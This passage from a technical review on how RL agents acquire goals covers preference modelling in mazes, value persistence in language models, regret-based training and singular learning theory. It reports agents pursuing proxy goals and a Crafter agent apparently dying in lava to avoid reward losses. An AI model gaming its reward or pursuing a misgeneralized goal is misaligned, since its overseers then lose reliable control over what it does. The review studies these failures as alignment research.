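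The theorem uses a weaker sense of "contain" than the probing studies. A table that listed the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, because an investigator could recover the transition probabilities from its entries. But in the 2025 definition paper, Li and colleagues deny that a lookup table that perfectly predicts tic-tac-toe boards has a model of the game. They require a simple map from internal activations to the world. Richens and colleagues say their proof doesn't show that an agent uses the information to plan.

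The assumptions also exclude most agents that researchers have studied closely. The cheese-seeking mouse and the Sokoban player each trained on one fixed task and can't accept a new goal as input, so the theorem implies nothing about whether they contain a world model.

### What a world model reveals about goals

Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which two of the three can help to determine the third. Planning uses a world model and a goal to find a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a world model to infer a goal, though it may need behavior from several environments to do so fully. Richens and colleagues' own method uses a policy and known goals to recover a world model. P-learning also requires the investigator to know the agent's reward functions, so neither method can discover an agent's unknown goals.

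An agent's world model alone is little help in identifying its goal. Letcher and colleagues trained two agents to drive an underpowered car in a valley, one to reach positions and the other to reach velocities. The transition models they recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Someone who saw only these models could not tell which agent had trained for which kind of goal.

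A world model can still narrow down an agent's possible goals, since an agent can't pursue anything its network has no information about. Omissions from the model can also be informative, such as the detours that the blind navigators forgot. But this evidence indicates which information was useful for the training task, and every goal that fits the task may need that same information.

Value estimates are more directly related to goals because they include reward. But an actor may not follow its critic, as in CoinRun, so investigators have to compare the estimates with behavior. In Crafter, 69.0% of episodes ended with the agent entering lava. Just before this, the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84% of cases, and food, water or energy had nearly run out in 99.2%. Lava ends the episode without any loss of reward, whereas an agent that starves from full health can lose up to 0.9. Naderi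 and colleagues conclude that the agent was ending episodes to avoid these losses.

Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, did not die in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often than the original agent. The penalty would also have discouraged accidents, so this doesn't prove that the original agent sought out the lava. It does show that an agent's knowledge of the game determines little about its behavior. An agent whose network encodes that thirst will reduce its health can use that information to look for water or to end the game by dying, and the reward for dying affects which it learns to do.

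## Predicting an agent's preferences from its training history

Brown and Young tried to predict an agent's goals from its training history alone, rather than infer them from what it has learned. They trained hundreds of agents on systematically varied goals, recorded what each one pursued in new situations, and built a small mathematical model to predict the results.

### 298 agents, 276 pairs of objects

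Each agent moves through randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes and sees the whole maze as an image. During training, a maze contains one goal object, such as a red cross. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching it and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it, with a limit of 200 steps. Goals come in three colors (red, blue and black) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). An agent that trains only on red crosses gets no information about whether to prefer a red ring or a blue cross.

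Brown and Young trained 12 agents on a single goal for 3 million steps, then trained copies of each for another 3 million steps on a red or black goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue second goals because red and blue each occupy one color channel of the image and should have similar effects. They trained another 190 agents with a distractor in the maze, a second object that didn't affect the reward. All 298 agents used PPO and the same convolutional network, with 4.8 million parameters.

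Brown and Young tested every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The 24 test objects included green ones and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, and made 276 pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes per pair, for a total of more than 8 million episodes across all agents.

### Coherent preferences

Because training never offered a choice between two rewarded objects, the agents could have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

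$$P(\text{A before B}) = \sigma(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Chess ratings work the same way. The formula can't describe an agent that prefers red rings to blue crosses, blue crosses to black pluses, and black pluses to red rings. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted its more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. Most of an agent's choices across 276 kinds of maze therefore fit on a list of 24 numbers. This is good evidence for learned goals in the behavioral sense, but the network need not contain anything like these scores.

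Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how much an agent values that feature. Shape usually mattered more than color, though this depended on the shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had little preference for diamonds. Black, the color of the maze walls, mattered least. Langosco and colleagues may have found a preference for color in their mazes partly because they compared different shapes and colors and used a different network.

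### Old values persist and block new ones

One agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. It learned to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to objects without those features. The second stage contained nothing blue and no diamonds, so nothing in it trained the agent to stop valuing them. The same pattern held across the agents trained in two stages.

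Another agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross. It ended up valuing red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than did an agent trained only on the red cross, even though the cross was the feature agents usually learned most strongly. This is probably because an agent that already pursues red objects will reach red crosses from the start of the second stage, so learning about the shape would add little reward. The training curves fit this explanation. Agents often did worse for a while when the goal changed, but some did not when the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

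Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a related effect in neural networks trained to classify data, using the example of a two-layer network and points that differ along two axes. When the points were shifted slightly so that the horizontal axis alone could separate them, the network did not use the vertical axis. Once the network can classify the points correctly using one feature, the errors that would have taught it the other disappear.

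Blocking also makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross shape much less if it came in the second goal instead of the first. When the goals shared no feature, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young's model replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, called latent variables and written **w**. It describes an object by a vector **φ** with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the rest. The agent's value for the object is

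$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here S is the 10 × 10 saliency matrix, which is the same for every agent. Its diagonal entries control how quickly agents learn to value each feature. The other entries let training on one feature raise or lower how much agents value another.

The model then simulates training without a maze or a network. It treats an episode as a choice between reaching the goal and reaching nothing, and sets the probability of reaching the goal to p = σ(v), where v is the goal's value. In each stage, the latent variables climb the gradient of

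$$J = p + \tau\,h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term stands for reward. The second is entropy, which is highest when p is one half and keeps the simulated agent from becoming completely certain. Without it, v would grow forever.

The gradient is a product of three parts. Since log((1 − p)/p) equals −v, the derivative of J with respect to p is 1 − τv. The derivative of p with respect to v is p(1 − p). Finally, the gradient of v with respect to **w** is Sᵀ**φ**. Together these give

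$$\nabla_w J = (1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi$$

All updates in a stage therefore point along the same line, and they stop when v reaches 1/τ, which acts as a target value. If a stage starts at **w**₀ and runs until the updates stop, it ends at

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

The latent variables that give the goal its target value form a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a plane. The formula projects **w** onto this hyperplane, moving it to the nearest point. A second stage projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal.

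The same geometry appears in simpler learning problems. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a linear model trained on one task after another makes a series of such projections, a procedure known as the Kaczmarz method for solving systems of equations. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that learning a whole task in this setting is equivalent to a single gradient step on a modified objective.

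Training with a distractor also lowers the value the agent places on the distractor's features. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, the increase and decrease in the value of red partly cancel, so the cross shape gains more value than the color. Moving the coin in some CoinRun training levels had a similar effect.

### A worked example

Suppose the only features are cross, red and black, in that order. Let S be the diagonal matrix with entries 2, 1 and 1, let the target value be 5, and let all latent variables start at zero.

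The first goal is a red cross, so **φ** = (1, 1, 0) and Sᵀ**φ** = (2, 1, 0), which has a squared length of 5. The goal's value is 5 short of the target, so the latent variables move by 5/5 times (2, 1, 0) and end at (2, 1, 0). Multiplying by S again gives values of 4 for the cross and 1 for red. The cross has twice the saliency of red but four times the value because S enters the calculation twice. Signal strength had the same squared effect in the first section's toy junction.

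The second goal is a black cross. Because it is a cross, it is already worth 4, which is 1 short of the target. The latent variables move by 1/5 times (2, 0, 1), from (2, 1, 0) to (2.4, 1, 0.2). The table compares the resulting values with those from other training histories.

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red cross only | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
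| Black cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Alternating many times | 4.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The example reproduces the effects Brown and Young found. Red keeps its value through the second stage, the shared cross shape becomes more valuable, and black ends with a value of 0.2, compared with 1 if the agent had trained only on the black cross. Swapping the stages swaps the values of red and black. If the two goals had no feature in common, their updates would be at right angles and the order would make no difference, at least with this simple S.

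The last row follows from a result that Evron and colleagues use: if some set of values satisfies every task, cycling through the tasks brings the model closer and closer to such a set. If the maze agents follow the model, designers could remove the effect of order by alternating between goals. Brown and Young trained each agent on at most two stages, so they did not test this.

### Testing the predictions

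The full model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 entries of S, the strength of the entropy term, and a starting value for the latent variables. Brown and Young fitted these to the choices of many agents at once. The diagonal entries of SSᵀ, called saliencies, measure how strongly each feature drives generalization. The fitted values match the earlier findings: 8.9 for crosses, about 6.1 for rings and pluses, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. With these figures and a starting value of zero, the projection formula attributes about two-thirds of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's. The off-diagonal entries also make diamonds similar to circles, so an agent trained on diamonds should be drawn to circles, a shape that never appeared in training.

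Brown and Young compared the model with several alternatives:

- The simultaneous model learns all the goals at once and ignores their order.
- The quadratic model can also value combinations of features, but training on one feature can't directly change another's value.
- The diagonal model has the same restriction and doesn't value combinations.
- The memoryless model considers only the last stage.

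The table shows the average prediction error, measured by the KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes. A perfect prediction has an error of zero. The three possible outcomes are reaching the first object, the second, or neither.

| Model | Fitted to all agents | Held-out training histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
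| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Simultaneous | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Quadratic | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| Diagonal | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The third column of results is the most impressive. With parameters fitted only to agents trained on one goal, the model predicted the preferences of agents trained on two, with about half the error of assigning equal probabilities. This comes close to passing the report's fifth test, which requires a prediction before anyone looks at the new agent, but falls short because Brown and Young designed the model to explain patterns they had already seen in two-stage agents.

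The poor results of the memoryless model show that earlier goals matter. The evidence that their order matters is much weaker, since the simultaneous model does almost as well as the model that simulates the stages in order. On held-out training histories, the difference between the two is smaller than the standard error of either. One reason is that order should matter only when two goals partly overlap. Of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors, 48 trained on two goals with no shared feature and 8 trained on the same goal twice, so swapping the stages should make much difference for only 40. The gap widens when the models predict two-stage agents' preferences from one-stage data, which suggests that simulating the stages in order helps most with unfamiliar training histories. Brown and Young concede that their model may not fully capture the effects of order.

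The lowest possible error is above zero. When Brown and Young fitted a separate value for every feature directly to each agent's choices, the error was 0.125. Fitting a separate value for every object reduced it to 0.092, so an agent's value for an object is not quite the sum of its values for the object's color and shape. Excluding near-ties, the model predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of pairs. When the researchers counted only episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, accuracy fell to 79.0%, probably because this brings in pairs that the agent mostly ignored. The 79.0% is more comparable to the 89.73% from scores fitted to each agent.

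### Persistence in language models

Language models also train in stages, and the opinions they express can depend on earlier stages. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, shifted these stances early and strongly. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed them less, although one method raised the average probability of a supportive stance on climate change by 0.27. The researchers attribute the smaller changes to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same opinions. Preference training did change the models' stances when the researchers used a dataset they had made with clearly opposed answers. Similarly, the maze agents' attraction to blue persisted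 because the later stage contained almost no information about it.

Persistence can also occur when later training directly opposes an earlier preference. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 on survey answers typical of Democrats and Republicans, mixed in different proportions. They then trained the copies further on new mixtures of answers to the same questions. The result depended on the method:

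- A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture removed any earlier preference.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to rate one answer above another, left the preference largely intact when the mixture was balanced. Removing a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers.
- Some training sequences used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers the model has produced. With these sequences, no mixture restored balance in some copies.

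Liu and colleagues suggest a reason when discussing a related result. If a model almost always chooses the same option, its sampled answers get similar rewards, which gives GRPO little to learn from. The projection formula misses this effect because it assumes that every stage reaches its target. The effect does appear in the gradient behind the formula, where the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the agent almost never chooses the goal. A strong aversion would therefore take a long time to reverse.

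*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared language model checkpoints that performed alike on tests of instruction following, refusals and capability after supervised fine-tuning. Identical further training reduced their refusals by different amounts because of differences late in pretraining. This is a more serious difficulty for Brown and Young's model, in which two agents that assign the same values to features have the same latent variables and so must respond identically to further training. Researchers could test this prediction in the mazes by training two agents with different histories but matching preferences on the same third goal.

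### Seeds and circuits

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a forum post, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, examining an agent midway through training can help predict how it will turn out, and early changes to training can have lasting effects. If it is low, later training may replace what the agent learned earlier. In the comments, one reader expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, while another pointed out that reinforcement learning often gives quite different results with different seeds. The post distinguishes several kinds of path dependence, and a model may show one without the others. Brown and Young's experiment measured sensitivity to the order of tasks, but not variation between seeds or whether early circuits survive later training.

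Brown and Young ran each training history with only one seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line on a black background, varying only the seed, and about as many preferred a red line to a green one as the reverse. A model that makes one prediction per training history could not be right about all of them. Brown and Young avoided this particular ambiguity by using colors that occupy at most one channel of the image. They also argue that their many related training histories serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for general patterns such as blocking, but the result for any single history, such as training on a red diamond and then a red cross, comes from one run. It is unclear how much of the model's remaining error comes from chance differences between runs.

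The study covers one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze. Its saliency matrix comes from the choices of agents already trained in this setup, so a designer with a new game or network would have to train and test a set of agents before predicting the preferences of others. The matrix shows that crosses are more salient than diamonds to this network, but not why.

Brown and Young also did not look inside the networks, so we don't know whether anything there corresponds to the ten latent variables. An agent that still goes to blue diamonds after training on red crosses may have kept its original circuit for finding them, or the second stage may have rebuilt the circuit while preserving the behavior. In the cheese-seeking network, by contrast, researchers found channels that track its target but did not establish how training produced them. Researchers could connect the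 two kinds of work by looking for a feature's value in the activations of Brown and Young's agents, editing it, and following it through checkpoints of the second stage.

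## The corner gridworld: simple policies first, complex ones later

Researchers have also tried to explain from general principles why an agent adopts a proxy goal and when it gives that goal up, whereas Brown and Young fitted a model to trained agents' choices. Their test case is a simplified version of the maze in which Langosco and colleagues' mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in a random place in a fraction α of training episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses reward only in the random episodes, so α controls how much it loses.

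*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mostly kept α at or below 10%, so the cheese was nearly always in the corner. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) removed the maze's inner walls and used values of α from 40% to 70%.

### Why high average return permits a proxy goal

An agent's regret in a level is the best possible expected return there minus the return the agent gets. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. A mouse that heads for the corner has no regret when the cheese is there, and its regret is at most 1 when the cheese is elsewhere. Its average regret is therefore at most α. Real training stops at a policy whose average return is only close to the best possible. If "close" means within ε, and α is no larger than ε, the corner-seeking mouse is an acceptable result of training.

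Minimax regret training replaces the fixed mixture of levels with an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Suppose a mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.8 in levels where the cheese is away from the corner. If 1% of levels are like this, its average regret is 0.008, but an adversary can raise it to 0.8 by choosing only these levels. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese has no regret in any level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy with a worst-case regret of at most ε also has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including those it meets after training.

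The guarantee holds even if the designer doesn't know the proxy goal, but the adversary must be able to choose levels where the goals conflict, and the reward must be correct in those levels. The adversary must also maximize regret rather than minimize return. Otherwise it could choose levels that no agent can solve, where an agent with the wrong goal does no worse than one with the right goal.

The argument about average return shows only that training may produce a corner-seeking mouse. Whether it does depends on which of the acceptable policies the learning algorithm tends to find.

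### Selecting levels by regret

The researchers compared training on random levels with two practical approximations of the adversary. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the same random generator, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to the levels it keeps. Both methods need an estimate of the best achievable return, ordinarily the highest return the agent had ever obtained on that level. Because the games were simple, the researchers could also calculate the exact value with a graph algorithm for comparison.

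In the corner maze, training on random levels needed an α of about 10% to succeed, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1% and some at lower values. ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three of the study's games at every nonzero α tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The other combinations failed when levels that separate the goals became too rare. Replay can keep such a level only after the generator has produced it, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. With edits that could do this, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even at α = 0, because the edits supplied the variety that the original levels lacked.

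In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL with the ordinary regret estimate did worse than random levels. Chests were scarce in the separating levels, so the agent rarely obtained a high return there by chance. The highest recorded return was therefore too low, which made the estimated regret too small, and the adversary failed to select the levels it should have. This weakness is general, because an agent that never pursues the intended goal never obtains the high return needed to estimate its regret accurately.

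### Measuring the complexity of a solution

Elliott and colleagues ask why training would favor the corner policy in the first place, which the argument about average return does not explain. A common answer is simplicity bias, a tendency of neural networks to learn simple solutions before complex ones. It is hard to give "simple" a measurable definition. Elliott and colleagues use one from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks.

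In these models, many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. The theory measures how much freedom a solution leaves the parameters. Take a solution with the lowest loss in its neighborhood, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of it. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The table gives three examples for a model with two parameters, x and y.

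| Loss near the solution | Settings with loss below ε | LLC |
|---|---|---:|
| x² + y² | A disk of area πε | 1 |
| x² | A strip of width 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| x⁴ | A strip of width 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first example, both parameters must be accurate. In the second, y can take any value. In the third, even x can move further before the loss rises noticeably. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) interprets the LLC as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that halves the remaining error. If every parameter must be accurate, as in the first example, the LLC is half the number of parameters, but in neural networks it can be far lower. A solution that is simple in this sense has a low LLC, but it can have many parameters (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

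### The trade-off between regret and complexity

Bayesian learning starts with a spread of probability over all parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. Reinforcement learning provides rewards instead of correct answers, so Elliott and colleagues treat regret as the measure of how badly a setting fits. After n episodes, a setting w has a weight proportional to

$$e^{-nG_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)$$

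Here $G_n(w)$ estimates the policy's regret from those episodes, with a correction because earlier policies collected them, and φ is the initial spread.

To compare two kinds of policy, we need the total weight of the region around each. Near a policy with regret G, only settings whose regret is within about 1/n of G keep much weight. They take up a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, and each has a weight of about $e^{-nG}$. The total is therefore about $e^{-nG}n^{-\lambda}$. Its negative logarithm is called the free energy:

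$$F \approx nG + \lambda \log n$$

The learner favors the region with the lowest free energy. The regret term grows in proportion to n, but the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win when n is small and lose when n is large. The preference switches at the point n* where

$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in regret}}$$

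Suppose a cheese-seeking policy has an LLC 20 higher than a corner-seeking one, and its regret is 0.05 lower. The ratio of the LLC difference to the regret difference is 400, which puts the switch to cheese-seeking near 3,200 episodes.

| Episodes | Cost of the corner policy's extra regret | Cost of the cheese policy's extra complexity | Favored policy |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 138 | Corner |
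| 3,000 | 150 | 160 | Corner |
| 3,500 | 175 | 163 | Cheese |
| 10,000 | 500 | 184 | Cheese |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. At 3,000 episodes they favor the corner policy by more than 20,000 to 1, and at 3,500 they favor the cheese policy by more than 100,000 to 1.

Halving the regret difference to 0.025 delays the switch to about 7,100 episodes. A policy that is optimal whenever the cheese is in the corner has regret proportional to α, the share of random episodes, so halving α should slightly more than double the time the agent takes to switch away from the corner policy. Training on levels with high regret should shorten this time, as should moving the coin in more of CoinRun's training levels. The formula also implies that longer training can make up for a smaller share of separating levels. The minimax regret study supports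 this only mildly, since training for much longer on random levels made agents only slightly more robust in its game with cheese and a dish.

### Opposing staircases

The theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but real agents learn by gradient descent, so Elliott and colleagues used the theory as a source of predictions to test. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) takes the same approach with networks trained without reward. Elliott and colleagues predicted that regret would fall in sudden drops between plateaus, and that the LLC would rise at each drop. Earlier studies had already observed learning in stages, so the prediction about the LLC is more distinctive.

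Their grid has 11 × 11 open squares. The mouse and the cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so the researchers could calculate regret exactly. The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers and no critic, trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint, they repeatedly changed the parameters with random noise, while pulling them back toward their starting values, and measured the average rise in regret. A small rise means many changes to the parameters leave the policy's performance intact.

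The main experiment used 25 seeds, with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

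The researchers detected all three stages in 23 of the 25 runs. Regret fell and the LLC rose in rapid steps at the transitions. The size of the network's weights increased steadily instead, so it is unlikely that the LLC estimate was only tracking weight growth.

This is good evidence that the LLC rises with the behavioral stages in this environment. We can learn little from it about how common such stages are, because the researchers chose these settings to get as many runs with two transitions as possible. They also defined the stages by hand after watching many agents train.

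Stopping training in stage 2 would have produced goal misgeneralization. The mouse would reach the corner competently but miss any cheese to its right or below it. The cheese would still influence its path, since it would choose a route through the cheese when one led to the corner.

### Changing the mixture and the discount factor

With α = 0 the agent has no reason to look for cheese away from the corner, and with α = 1 it has no reason to favor the corner. Elliott and colleagues tested four intermediate values of α, from 0.4 to 0.7, with discount factors of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and trained 14 or 15 seeds for each of the twelve combinations.

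All the agents reached stage 1 early. A higher discount factor delayed stage 2. This makes sense because the aimless movement of stage 1 wastes steps, and a delayed reward loses less value when the discount factor is higher. With a discount factor of 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped stage 2 and went directly from random upward and leftward movement to seeking the cheese. At 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some agents skipped it.

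The researchers found that a simple formula described when agents moved from stage 1 to stage 2, measured in gradient steps:

$$t \approx -180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

For α = 0.6, this formula gives about 740 steps with a discount factor of 0.97 and 990 with 0.98. The largest error was 9.1%, but the researchers fitted the formula's three coefficients to the observed times instead of deriving them from the theory. It is also puzzling that a larger α delays the move to stage 2 in the fitted formula, since Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger α gives the agent more reason to leave stage 1.

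### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The free energy formula does not predict the timing of these transitions. At α = 0.6, a stage 2 mouse misses the cheese in a little over 40% of episodes, which lowers its average return by roughly 0.37. The difference in LLC between stages 2 and 3 is about 203. With these values, the formula gives a switch at about 4,600 episodes, which is within the first gradient step, since each step used experience from 9,600 copies of the environment. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the agent was still in stage 2 after 2,000 gradient steps, or about 19 million episodes.

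To check that the LLC was not simply regret in other units, the researchers compared how much it rose for each unit of regret removed. It rose more per unit from stage 1 to stage 2 than from stage 2 to stage 3. Taken at face value, this means that stage 3 overtakes stage 2 before stage 2 overtakes stage 1, so an ideal Bayesian learner would skip stage 2, which gradient descent passed through. The LLC estimates are noisy and may be biased, which could explain the mismatch. Gradient descent may also pass through stage 2 because it changes a policy in small steps, which the formula leaves out by describing a learner that compares all policies at once.

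Elliott and colleagues make only qualitative predictions and describe the link to gradient descent as an open problem. Their theorem also assumes that the environment has deterministic transitions, or a slightly weaker condition. For suboptimal policies, such as those in stages 1 and 2, it needs a further condition that researchers would have to check in each case. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects more generally that singular learning theory becomes exact only as data goes to infinity, and that with finite data its errors could be very large for networks with many parameters.

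According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), gradient descent approximates Bayesian sampling if its steps and batches are small and its noise is about equally strong in all directions. These conditions probably don't hold for the gridworld agents, which were trained with large batches and an optimizer that adapts its step sizes.

Late in stage 3 of every run, the LLC gradually fell although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that gradient descent was moving towards simpler ways to represent the same policy. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a mechanism that could cause this. Consider the loss x⁴y², which is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the x-axis and 1/4 on the y-axis. The x-axis is the floor of a valley that widens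 as x approaches zero. If the parameters start there, noise keeps pushing them off the floor, and the gradient that pushes them back also pushes them towards the wider part. They eventually reach the y-axis and stay there, so the LLC has halved even though the loss started and ended near zero.

Larsson derives a general description of such drift for noise that is equally strong in all directions. The proof does not show that the noisy process converges to this description. It also assumes a fixed loss, while in reinforcement learning the agent's behavior changes the data. The fall in the gridworld agents' LLC is therefore consistent with a known mechanism, but nobody has confirmed the cause.

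### What the LLC leaves out about goals

The LLC is a single number and doesn't identify what an agent is pursuing. The researchers couldn't tell from an estimate of 126 that the mouse prefers the corner. They learned that by examining its behavior in every possible arrangement. To predict a goal with the free energy formula, they would first need a list of candidate policies and an LLC for each, and so far they have estimated LLCs only from agents that had already learned the policies. Brown and Young's model makes more specific predictions about what an agent will pursue.

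The LLC might still reveal changes that don't show up in reward. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated it for trained agents using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the stage 2 and stage 3 policies both have zero regret. The transition between these stages still often appeared as a spike or a change in slope. But these estimates varied much more within and between seeds than the original ones, so they are not yet a reliable sign that an agent's behavior elsewhere has changed.

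The experiments also don't show that complexity causes the order of the stages. Complex policies might appear later because gradient descent takes longer to build them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change a policy's LLC without changing its reward, then see whether agents learn a different policy.

### Choosing data to obtain a structure

Wang and Murfet carried out a test of this kind on networks trained without reward. Murfet is also a co-author of the gridworld study. They call their method patterning, and its aim is to work backward from a desired internal structure to the training data that would produce it. They begin by estimating how much extra weight on each training example would change quantities such as the LLC of a particular solution. If χ is the table of these effects and dμ is the desired change, the smallest suitable change to the example weights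 is

$$dh = \chi^{\dagger}\, d\mu$$

where χ† is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that such a table has.

They tried the method on a language model with two layers and 3 million parameters, targeting the induction circuit, the first section's example, which continues repeated text. They identified the tokens most closely linked to the circuit and multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models at each setting. A multiplier of zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and higher multipliers made it form sooner. This is a fairly easy test, because the tokens mostly repeated earlier text, which is what the circuit predicts.

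The other experiment is closer to the problem of competing goals. Small transformers learned to judge whether sequences of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in an invalid order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the counts. Wang and Murfet looked for examples that affected the LLC of one solution more than the other. They made more examples of those types and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset. Only networks that check nesting reject the omitted sequences, so accuracy on them shows which rule a network learned.

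| Training data | Intended effect | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---:|
| Original | None | 31.0% |
| Extra sequences that are nearly nested | Raise the LLC of checking nesting | 0.4% |
| Extra sequences with nearly equal counts | Raise the LLC of comparing counts | 49.7% |

The nearly nested sequences worked as intended. They raised the LLC of the networks that checked nesting, barely changed it for those that compared counts, and led all 100 new networks to compare counts. The sequences with nearly equal counts also shifted the results in the intended direction, but they did not change the LLC as intended. They lowered it for both solutions, and more for checking nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their calculation, which is valid for very small changes to the data, may have been inaccurate for changes this large.

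The result is surprising because both rules give the same answer on every added example. In CoinRun, by contrast, the levels with a moved coin directly penalized agents that ran past it. The parentheses experiment is causal evidence that training data can influence which of two perfect solutions a network learns without contradicting either. It is weaker evidence that the LLC was the reason, because the added sequences may also have changed other aspects of training.

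Patterning has only been proposed for reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues suggest using it to adjust the reward or the distribution of starting positions. Wang and Murfet say it might be possible to make "go to the corner" more complex relative to "go to the cheese", but stress that such uses remain in the future. Patterning also takes a lot of computation. Calculating the effects for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the language model. To test patterning directly in the gridworld, researchers could keep the cheese in the corner throughout training, change only where the mouse starts, and try to produce a mouse that seeks the cheese wherever it is.

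## Language models: what reinforcement learning changes inside them

Most of the agents in earlier sections started from random weights, so training had to build all their circuits. A language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins. It can already do arithmetic, follow instructions and imitate many kinds of writer, so reward may mostly select and strengthen existing computations.

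The training method, GRPO, favors selection because it can reinforce a correct answer only if the model writes one. If the model solves a math problem in 23.5% of attempts, a group of 16 answers contains at least one correct answer 98.6% of the time. If it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, 98.4% of groups contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from them.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that a behavior that first appears after reinforcement learning may have been absent from the original model or merely improbable. Researchers can seldom tell from behavior alone whether training built a skill or selected an existing one, so they have compared the networks' weights and activations before and after training.

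### Which weights change

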